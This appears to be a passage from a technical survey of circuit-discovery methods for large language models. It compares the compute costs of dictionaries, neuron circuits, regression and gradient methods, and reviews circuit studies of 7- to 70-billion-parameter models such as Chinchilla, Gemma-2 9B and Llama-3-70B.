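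The researchers chose the features by training an on-or-off mask over all of them to match the model's logit difference with as few features as possible. They replaced omitted features with their average activations. On subject–verb agreement, indirect objects and two tasks about the output of Python code, the learned masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients with the same number of features. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On a task about looking up names in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance.

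In the lookup task, the model has to give a person's age if the name is a key in the dictionary, and an error message if it is not. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, wherever the repetition occurs, which suggested that the model would wrongly give an age for a name that appeared only as a value. To test this, the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value instead of a key, so that looking up "Ethan" should give an error. The model put 66% probability on "1", the start of an age, and only 8% on the start of the error message.

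With so few SAEs, the researchers could also leave out error nodes. Many feature circuits include them to stop reconstruction errors from building up, but they carry information that no feature represents. With a worse SAE, error nodes carry more of the computation, so the circuits need fewer features and can look better.

Gemma 9B has 42 layers, so three SAEs per layer would make 126 SAEs instead of four. The table compares the compute needed to train different arrangements for the 80-layer model, using the same formula, 3 billion tokens and 125,000 features per dictionary or CLT layer.

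| Dictionaries for an 80-layer model | Parameters | H100-hours | Memory with gradients and Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAEs at 8 layers | 16 billion | 160 | 0.2 TB |
| One transcoder per layer | 164 billion | 1,600 | 2.3 TB |
| Three SAEs per layer | 492 billion | 4,900 | 6.9 TB |
| CLT, dense products | 3.4 trillion | 34,000 | 48 TB |

The arrangement that requires the least compute defeats much of the purpose of circuit discovery, because the circuit shows which information the model needs at each chosen layer but not which heads or MLPs produced it, or how. If the model computes something early and uses it only at the end, the circuit needs a feature for it at every SAE in between. This made the circuit for indirect objects large and hard to read, since each name needed its own feature at all four points.

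### Dictionaries for large open models

Few research groups can train a full set of dictionaries for a large model, so most feature-circuit studies use dictionaries that others have released. As of 2026, the largest open model with public transcoders for every layer appears to be Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind (2025) announced these transcoders in December 2025 as part of Gemma Scope 2. They come in two sizes for every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features each. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the full set of larger transcoders has about 175 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model.

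Google released CLTs only for the two smallest models in the family (270 million and 1 billion parameters). The CLTs that Hanna and colleagues list for circuit-tracer are also for small models, Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In 2025, *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from the feature-exploration website Neuronpedia, announced open CLTs for both models, along with a training library from EleutherAI. This casts doubt on Draye and colleagues' belief that CLT-Forge was the first open-source code to train a CLT on a model of that size. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, still used Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

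Researchers have SAEs for models with 70 billion parameters, but apparently no public set of transcoders. The company Goodfire released SAEs for two models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* maps the larger model's features at a single intermediate layer, which is enough to study what the model represents there but not to trace a computation from input to output. Neuronpedia's 2026 catalogue lists SAEs for other large models, including Olmo 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

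The availability of dictionaries has limited what researchers study. Hanna and Ameisen call their work on Qwen3 the largest feature-circuit study of open models so far. They also tested the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but traced no circuits in it because transcoders were available only for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Some groups train their own transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports training them for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 32 H200 GPUs with a batch size of 4,096. The training loss levelled off after about 4,000 steps, so a usable set of transcoders for an 8-billion-parameter model may need less training than Anthropic's estimates assume.

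Transcoders also cover only the MLPs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added dictionaries for attention, so that the graph includes the attention blocks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. A full set of attention dictionaries for a larger model would require training another dictionary for every layer.

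## Circuits from native neurons and recorded activations

Using an MLP's own neurons as features would avoid the compute needed to train a dictionary. Most circuit studies have not used them because many neurons appear polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Other methods keep the model's ordinary components but, instead of patching, look for structure in activations or gradients recorded during normal runs.

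### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. They traced the earlier, worse results for neurons to two choices.

One difference was that earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs instead of its neuron activations. The last matrix in each MLP, the down-projection, mixes 14,336 neuron activations into the 4,096 outputs that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which favours representing something meaningful in a single neuron, but nothing similar favours a single output coordinate. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

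The other choice was the scoring method. With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. RelP, which uses a single backward pass with modified rules, eliminated this difference.

The main test was subject–verb agreement. It used four sentence templates, which gave prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. On 40 new pairs, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. The SAEs in the comparison had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and their circuits could also include error nodes. Neurons also did about as well as SAE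 features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Scoring takes little compute. If the prompts have about ten tokens each, three passes over 300 pairs take 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, which an H100 can do in less than a second at the speed assumed earlier. By contrast, training a CLT for an 80-layer model would take tens of thousands of H100-hours before the first prompt could be analyzed.

Corrupted prompts are also optional. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron against zero instead of its activation on a corrupted prompt, neurons still gave the smallest circuits. A zero baseline is useful for studying behaviours where there is no obvious minimal change to make to the prompt.

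#### The edges are less sparse

Arora and colleagues found the edges by taking the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and computing the direct effect of each one on the others, blocking the paths through the MLPs in between. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. That is about 20% of the candidates, since 1,000 neurons have at most 499,500 pairs from an earlier neuron to a later one, though they report it as 10%. Each neuron has about 100 incoming edges on average, which is far too many to read.

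Each target neuron also needs its own backward pass, as in an attribution graph. The arithmetic for 1,000 passes over a ten-token prompt would take about a third of a second on an H100. The actual time is longer because the published code runs the passes one after another, which leaves the GPU mostly idle.

#### Naming state capitals

To test two-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had used a CLT to find matching groups in another model.

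They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as expected from the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling any of the six groups except "state" changed the top answer. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

This is good evidence that the 23 chosen neurons are labeled correctly, but they make up less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

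### Whether most neurons are understandable

A small circuit is only useful if its neurons have functions that people can understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons do, but called the essay an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which had earlier released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B.

Cammarata hypothesizes that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. He thinks a neuron usually starts by detecting one thing and later comes to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it detect only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

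A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

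The essay also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The detailed evidence therefore comes from a much smaller model than the largest ones the essay mentions.

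#### How Goodfire scored its descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues then tested whether another model could use a description in three ways:

- In the detection test, the judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the simulation test, it predicted strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
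- In the synthesis test, it wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the weakest evidence of the three. Random text is easy to rule out, so even a vague description like "text about Colorado" could score well. Simulation is a harder test because the predicted values have to work inside the model, but restricting it to strong activations leaves out the part of a neuron's behaviour that is hardest to describe.

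Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction by showing that weak activations have little effect on the model's predictions. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

#### Replies

Some researchers doubt the broader claim, though they question the evidence more than they defend learned features. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

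*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a more detailed reply, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose because larger models have so many more neurons.

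| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's test also left alone the shared expert, the part of each MLP that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons in the count, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

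These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit, which only has to reproduce the choice between two verb forms and can leave every other neuron at its average activation. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons. So neuron circuits may stay small for narrow tasks even if a complete account of one token keeps growing with model size.

Automated descriptions may not capture what a neuron does to the output, since most are based on the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention John. In their samples, neurons added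 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Using neurons avoids the compute needed to train a dictionary, but neurons still need descriptions, as learned features do. Llama-3-70B has 2.3 million neurons. If an agent of the same size processed 100,000 tokens to describe each one, describing them all would take about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 18,000 H100-hours. Describing only the 257 neurons in a circuit like the one for Texas would take about two H100-hours.

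### Reading influence from one forward pass

Ferrando and Voita introduced information flow routes in 2024 and applied the method to Llama-2-7B. It works backwards from the output, keeping the components that contribute most to each sum in the residual stream. All the values it uses come from one ordinary forward pass, so it needs no patching or gradients.

Information flow routes are now mainly of historical interest because a large contribution may not be relevant to the task. Arora and colleagues list an average circuit-model distance of 0.59 for the method on Llama 3.1, using the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, where lower is better. Random circuits scored 0.74, while plain EAP and RelP both scored 0.08. On the indirect-object task, information flow routes did worse than random circuits, with 0.83 against 0.74.

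### CircuitLasso

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which records activations on many prompts because a single run cannot show which activations change together. It then predicts each activation from earlier ones with a sparse linear model.

Let H hold the activations from L locations, each d numbers wide, for M prompts. CircuitLasso solves

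$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \|H - A^\top H\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of activation $i$ in the prediction of activation $j$. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit. Later locations may not predict earlier ones, so the graph has no cycles.

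#### When regression takes less compute

After the forward passes, Yin and colleagues give the cost as

$$O\left(\frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

The regression fits d² weights for each of the L(L − 1)/2 pairs of locations, and the solver needs on the order of 1/√ε rounds to come within ε of the best solution. The compute for the regression doesn't depend on prompt length, because each location supplies one vector per prompt. EAP-IG runs more passes over every token, so regression compares better on longer prompts.

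For a model with S layers and MLPs f times as wide as the residual stream, CircuitLasso beats EAP-IG on prompts of n tokens if

$$n > \frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

This applies when n is much smaller than d. When n is much larger than d, the condition is n > √(L(L − 1)d / (24S√ε)).

The table applies the first condition to models with two locations per layer, with f = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁴. Yin and colleagues count only one extra forward and one extra backward pass for EAP-IG, but five integration steps need five of each. If the backward passes skip the weight gradients, EAP-IG's extra work is 3.3 times what they count. The last column uses this larger figure.

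| Model | Locations | Break-even length, published count | Break-even length, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | 32 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 88 tokens | 26 tokens |
| Llama-3-70B | 160 | 221 tokens | 66 tokens |

These lengths are rough because the formulas ignore differences in how efficiently the code runs. The break-even length still grows with depth, because the number of pairs of locations grows quadratically while the number of passes stays the same. For the short prompts used in most circuit studies, regression loses its advantage in the largest models.

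Storing a full set of weights at 32 bits would also take 135 GB for Llama-3-8B and 3.4 TB for Llama-3-70B. The solver can fit each predicted activation separately, so it doesn't have to hold the whole set at once.

For SAE features, CircuitLasso fits one pair of locations at a time, which takes O(MD²/√ε) computation for dictionaries with D features. Two dictionaries with 256,000 features each have 66 billion possible edges between them.

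#### Accuracy and running time on InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues used its 16 main synthetic cases and an indirect-object case. They measured error as structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that differ between the recovered circuit and the true one. The times are averages per case on one A100.

| Method | Average edge errors | Average time |
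|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s |

The linear version was three times as fast as EAP-IG and almost as accurate. Missing edges made up 81% of its errors. Yin and colleagues left out RelP because, they said, it takes as long as EAP-IG. But RelP needs only one backward pass, so its running time should be closer to EAP's. The linear version would then be about twice as fast as RelP.

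#### The 9-billion-parameter test

Yin and colleagues also used the method on Gemma-2-9B but did not trace a circuit through it. The task was to predict a person's profession from a biography after training on data in which profession and gender were correlated. They ranked the SAE features at a single layer by their weight in the prediction, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero.

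This took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, which chooses features by intervening on them. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after retraining the classifier. SHIFT reached 77.1% before retraining and 96.0% after. A simpler baseline, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features, reached 95.0%, so results on this task are weak evidence of the value of finding circuits.

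Yin and colleagues traced only one circuit across layers of SAE features, in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences from a grammaticality test. They leave tracing one in a modern model to future work.

### What recorded activations cannot establish

Regression finds activations that predict each other, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose an early head detects a plural subject and sends this information to two later components, B and C. Both have an activation of 1 for plural subjects and 0 otherwise. If the recordings leave out the early head and B comes before C, the regression draws an edge from B to C with a weight of 1, even though patching B would not change C.

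Fixing the order of the layers determines the direction of a possible edge but not whether the edge exists. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences.

More prompts of the same kind would not solve the problem. If two earlier activations are always equal in the data, no regression can determine which one the model uses. A component with the same activation on every prompt also gets no edges, even if removing it would break the behaviour. An intervention resolves both cases because it creates combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

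Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies and warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects. The skeleton could still serve as the first stage of a search that then patches only the edges it contains, but this search would not recover any edges the skeleton missed.

False discoveries are also a problem for other interpretability methods. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including some causal ones, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A simple check for CircuitLasso would be to fit the same regression to an untrained copy of the model.

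### Gradient spectra and host memory

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Spectral Circuit Analysis, a weight-gradient method that also avoids patching. Their experiments used 100 prompts per task, with five paraphrases each. Within each layer's attention or MLP block, the method uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the prompts' average gradients. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it has a large share of those directions and the block's gradients point the same way across prompts.

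The ranking is accurate for the highest-scoring heads. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, an average of 9.3 of the top 10 heads belonged to the known 26-head circuit, compared with about 16 of the top 26.

The GPU has little to do in this method, and most of the memory it needs is on the host computer:

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters analysed | 84 million | 130 million |
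| Peak GPU memory | 1–2 GB | 2–3 GB |
| Peak host memory | about 50 GB | about 75 GB |
| Additional scratch space | about 80 GB | about 130 GB |
| Time on one RTX A6000 | 1.5–3 min | 2.5–5 min |

The scratch space is on tmpfs, a file system that normally keeps its files in main memory, so the full memory requirements are closer to 130 GB and 205 GB.

With N prompts, P paraphrases of each and D parameters, the three main buffers take 4ND + ND + 2NPD bytes. For 100 prompts and five paraphrases, that is 1,500 bytes per parameter. The MLPs and attention output matrices of Llama-3-8B have about 6.2 billion parameters, so analysing them would take 9.3 TB. Analysing only the attention output matrices would take 0.8 TB.

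Much of this is probably avoidable. The scores use the gradients only to compute inner products between prompts, so the code could keep a 100 × 100 table of these products for each head or MLP matrix and discard the gradients. It would have to process a few matrices at a time and repeat the backward passes for each group. Zhang and colleagues name such variants as the next step towards models with billions of parameters.

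## What circuit studies of 7 to 70 billion parameter models found

Researchers have rarely searched every edge of a large model. Bhaskar and colleagues did so in CodeLlama-13B, and Wu and Barez scored every edge of Llama-3-8B for single prompts. Most other studies saved compute by testing whole heads, choosing a few token positions or looking only at the last step before the output. Each shortcut also limits what a study can find.

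### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla 70B

In 2023, most circuit work still used models of GPT-2's size. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Like Llama-3-70B, Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla turns the answer it has chosen into the letter A, B, C or D. It does not cover how the model knows which answer is right. It uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The study needed a large model because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%.

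The search started with the components that write directly to the output. The final residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own share to each letter's logit. For a component with output $f(p)$ at the last token of prompt $p$, that share is

$$\Delta_f(p) = \frac{1}{r_p}\,W_{ABCD}\,f(p)$$

where $r_p$ is the divisor in the final normalisation and $W_{ABCD}$ holds the rows of the output matrix for the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average of the four values, so that a component that raises all the letters equally scores zero.

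One forward pass per prompt gives this number for all 5,200 components. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, and Lieberum and colleagues patched only those. If the prompts have about 100 tokens each, patching all 5,200 components would take about five H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, while patching 45 would take less than three minutes.

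Computation was therefore probably not the main difficulty. Nanda, a co-author, described the infrastructure as a massive pain and the project as many months of manual work.

To test the 45 components together, the researchers replaced the components' activations with those from a prompt with a different correct answer. The model then usually gave the other prompt's correct letter, retaining most of its normal accuracy.

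Direct effects only roughly predicted the total effects, which the researchers measured by patching one component at a time. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect, because it moves information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where later heads use it. A search based only on direct effects can miss heads like this one.

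#### The correct-letter heads

The most interesting of the 32 heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy its letter to the output. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, and each label comes before the text of its answer, so the label "B" can't contain information about whether the text after it is right. The model probably identifies the right option first, then uses these heads to look up its letter.

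Some of the other heads attend to all four labels about equally, and some attend mostly to one letter, whatever the answer is. Most of the 13 MLPs also favour one or two particular letters. The model's general ability to answer these questions seems to come partly from components specialised for particular letters.

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct-letter heads use to find the label. For each head, they collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels on 1,024 prompts and subtracted the averages. Using singular value decomposition, they found that three directions captured 65–80% of the remaining variation in these 128-dimensional vectors. Keeping only these three directions did not noticeably reduce the heads' effect on the answer.

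In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer point towards the matching cluster. Some of this compression comes from the task itself, because four cluster centres span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. We would therefore expect three dimensions from any head that tells four labels apart and ignores everything else.

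#### Why the explanation stayed partial

The researchers hypothesized that the three dimensions represent position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the dimensions should work equally well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

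The queries and keys for unusual labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use both position in a list and the identity of the letters A to D. Their pseudocode for the algorithm is a few lines long and only a first approximation. It would not predict what the model does with labels like 1, 2, C and D.

They also studied only the end of the circuit in detail. How the model finds the right answer remains unknown, as do most of the components that feed into the 45.

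### Off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 9B

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and asked for 3+3. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7. The corrupted prompt contains the same problems with correct answers, so the comparison is with the ordinary sum, 6.

They used path patching between attention heads, working backwards from the output. They first measured how much each head affects the output, then how much each head affects the values of the heads they had just found. They left out the MLPs. Gemma-2 9B has 672 heads, and testing all of them against one target with 100 prompts took about two hours on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, or about a tenth of a second per head per prompt.

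The search had about 11 targets (the output and ten heads), which would take about 22 GPU-hours. It involved at most 7,400 tests, while the model has about 721,000 edges according to the edge-counting formula. The low number of tests depends on the circuit having few heads at each stage, since each new head adds a target.

Compute still limited the study. The researchers searched with only four examples in each prompt, where the model's accuracy was 33%, and ran later tests with 16, where it was 86%. A search on prompts the model usually gets wrong could easily miss heads that matter when it succeeds.

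#### Three groups of heads

The circuit has three groups of heads:

1. At each wrong-looking answer in the examples, such as the 3 in "1+1=3", one group attends to the equals sign just before it. The model has probably computed the ordinary sum there, so these heads can register the difference.
2. At the final equals sign, six "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and add the "+1" to the residual stream.
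3. Four heads in the last two layers seem to weigh the two possible answers, though Ye and colleagues are less sure what these heads do.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from ordinary addition prompts, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the six function induction heads are necessary for the task.

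They also added each head's output to the model's activations on a simple prompt that calls for copying a number. Each head performed only part of the function. One raised the logit of the next number, another lowered the logit of the original number, and a third raised the logits of all larger digits. These three heads and three weaker ones that the search had missed together produced something close to adding one.

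#### Faithfulness and missing heads

The faithfulness of the whole circuit was 78.4%. With the ordinary answer's logit minus the off-by-one answer's as the score, that figure comes from

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 0.784$$

The full model scored −1.26 on off-by-one prompts, so on average it favoured the off-by-one answer. The circuit recovered most of the score difference between ordinary and off-by-one addition, but it scored 0.56, so on average it still favoured the ordinary sum.

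Ye and colleagues tried adding each remaining head to the circuit in turn. Six of them together raised faithfulness to 89%, which would put the score at about −0.3. The search had left out all six because each changed the output by less than its 2% threshold. This extra round tests only one circuit per remaining head, so it makes sense to add it to any search that ranks heads individually.

#### Other models and tasks

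The researchers repeated the path patching in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral-v0.1 7B. All three models had the same groups of heads, although the third group was weaker and less consistent in Mistral. In Llama-2, the function induction heads added a number closer to two than to one, and the model solved only 6% of problems with single-digit numbers.

Disabling the six Gemma heads also reduced accuracy on other tasks with an unexpected extra step: shifting multiple-choice answers by one letter, encoding letters with a Caesar cipher and adding in base 8. Models can get some base-8 problems right with a shortcut, adding in base 10 and then sometimes adding 2 to a digit. When both digits needed correcting, Gemma got only 16 of 100 problems right.

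### Answers from a document in Llama-3-70B

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for circuits in a more practical task, in which the model answers a question with words from a passage it is given. They changed facts in the passages to distinguish answers taken from the passage from answers the model had memorized. For example, if the passage puts the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, an answer of "New York" must come from the passage.

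The researchers searched heads, whole attention layers and MLPs, but only at the last token and mainly for direct effects on the output. Each test replaces one component's contribution to the final sum with its value from an unrelated passage and question. The component's score is 1 minus the remaining probability of the original answer. The researchers then added components in order of score until replacing them all at once almost removed the original answer.

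Testing only a component's direct effect on the output takes much less compute, because the layers in between are held fixed and don't need to be rerun. Each test needs only the final normalisation and the output matrix, which take about 2 billion FLOPs in Llama-3-70B, compared with 28 trillion for a forward pass over a 200-token passage. Once the components' outputs are saved, testing all 5,200 components on 1,000 questions would take about 22 seconds of arithmetic on an H100.

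A search can also use fewer questions. In Llama-3-8B, a search with 200 questions found the same 14 heads as one with 1,000, in a slightly different order.

#### Heads that point to the source

Basu and colleagues list a circuit of 13 heads for Llama-3-70B, most of them in the last third of the model. A few attend almost entirely to the words in the passage that contain the answer. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. Head 19 in layer 52 was the best of these heads, and it still found the right words in longer passages.

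This gives a simple way to show where an answer came from. The method reads this one head's attention as the model writes each word and returns the passages with the highest values, so it needs no extra forward passes. On several question-answering benchmarks, the same method with heads from smaller models did better than using gradients or asking the model to quote its source.

The tests of the circuit itself also used smaller models. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, disabling the circuit's direct connections to the output reduced accuracy much more than disabling random ones. About ten heads were enough to explain answers from the passage, while answers from memory required more than 30, and the two sets overlapped little. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Basu and colleagues report which heads scored highest and how well they point to the source, but not how removing the circuit affects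 accuracy. They also found a second level of components in Llama-3-8B but did not work out what these do.

#### One circuit from several mechanisms

When the questions in a set vary, a single circuit can also combine several mechanisms and make them look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with mixtures of two tasks on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The circuit for one task did not explain the other, but a single circuit found from the mixture was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. In one equal mixture of arithmetic and another task, the two tasks shared 28% of the circuit's top edges, while 15% belonged only to arithmetic and 55% only to the other task.

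High faithfulness on varied prompts is therefore weak evidence of a single mechanism. Basu and colleagues partly address this by comparing the circuits for different kinds of fact, such as countries and languages. They found that the circuits were similar.

### Filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters finds items in a list that match a description, such as the fruit in a list of objects. It found that certain attention heads in the middle layers hold the description in their query and compare it with a key for each item.

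To test this, they took a head's query from a prompt that asks for the fruit in one list and inserted it into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in another. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the second list. Changing one head usually did not change the answer, because the other heads still had the original description.

They therefore learned a mask over the queries of all 5,120 heads at the last token. With $q^{\text{fruit}}$ and $q^{\text{vehicle}}$ as a head's queries in the two prompts and $m$ as its mask, the head uses

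$$q = m\,q^{\text{fruit}} + (1 - m)\,q^{\text{vehicle}}$$

The training raises the logit of the fruit in the new list, lowers the logits of the other items and penalises large masks. It adjusts 5,120 numbers, compared with 39.7 million for a mask on every edge of a model this size. With 1,024 prompts of about 60 tokens, one round of training would take about a minute of arithmetic on an H100. The paper reports using A100 and A6000 GPUs but does not say how many hours they ran.

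The mask kept 79 heads, or 1.5% of the total. It did better than sets of the same size chosen by the heads' individual effects or by their attention patterns.

#### How general the heads are

Sen Sharma and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the model ranked the item that matched the inserted description above every other item in the list. On 512 new prompts for each kind of description, the same 79 heads gave these results:

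| Description | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Type of object, such as fruit | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Landmark's country | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Word that rhymes | 4% |

The researchers had selected the heads using only the first kind of description, so the result for professions is good evidence of a general mechanism. The failure on rhymes suggests that the heads compare meanings and that the model uses something else for sounds.

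The query might have contained the answer ("plum") instead of the description ("fruit"). To rule this out, the researchers took queries from prompts whose lists had no fruit. The transfer still worked 80% of the time. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model search for items in either category, with 65% success.

Disabling the 79 heads at the last token lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on the task of choosing an item, while disabling 79 random heads lowered it only to 99.6%. The researchers learned separate masks for counting items and for checking whether a matching item exists. Disabling the heads those masks selected left accuracy at about 90% for counting and 99% for checking, so the model can do these tasks in another way.

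#### Asking the question first

The transfer almost stopped working when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result with the item. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the items' activations so that only the wrong item was marked as a match. When they also patched the last two tokens in an early or middle layer, the model chose that item.

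The choice of prompts therefore affected the circuit as much as the search method did. A study that used only one order would have found a real mechanism but missed another that the model uses for the same question.

The researchers also found filter heads in Gemma-27B, Llama-8B and Gemma-9B. In the two smaller models, the heads transferred about as well between descriptions of objects but less well across different tasks.

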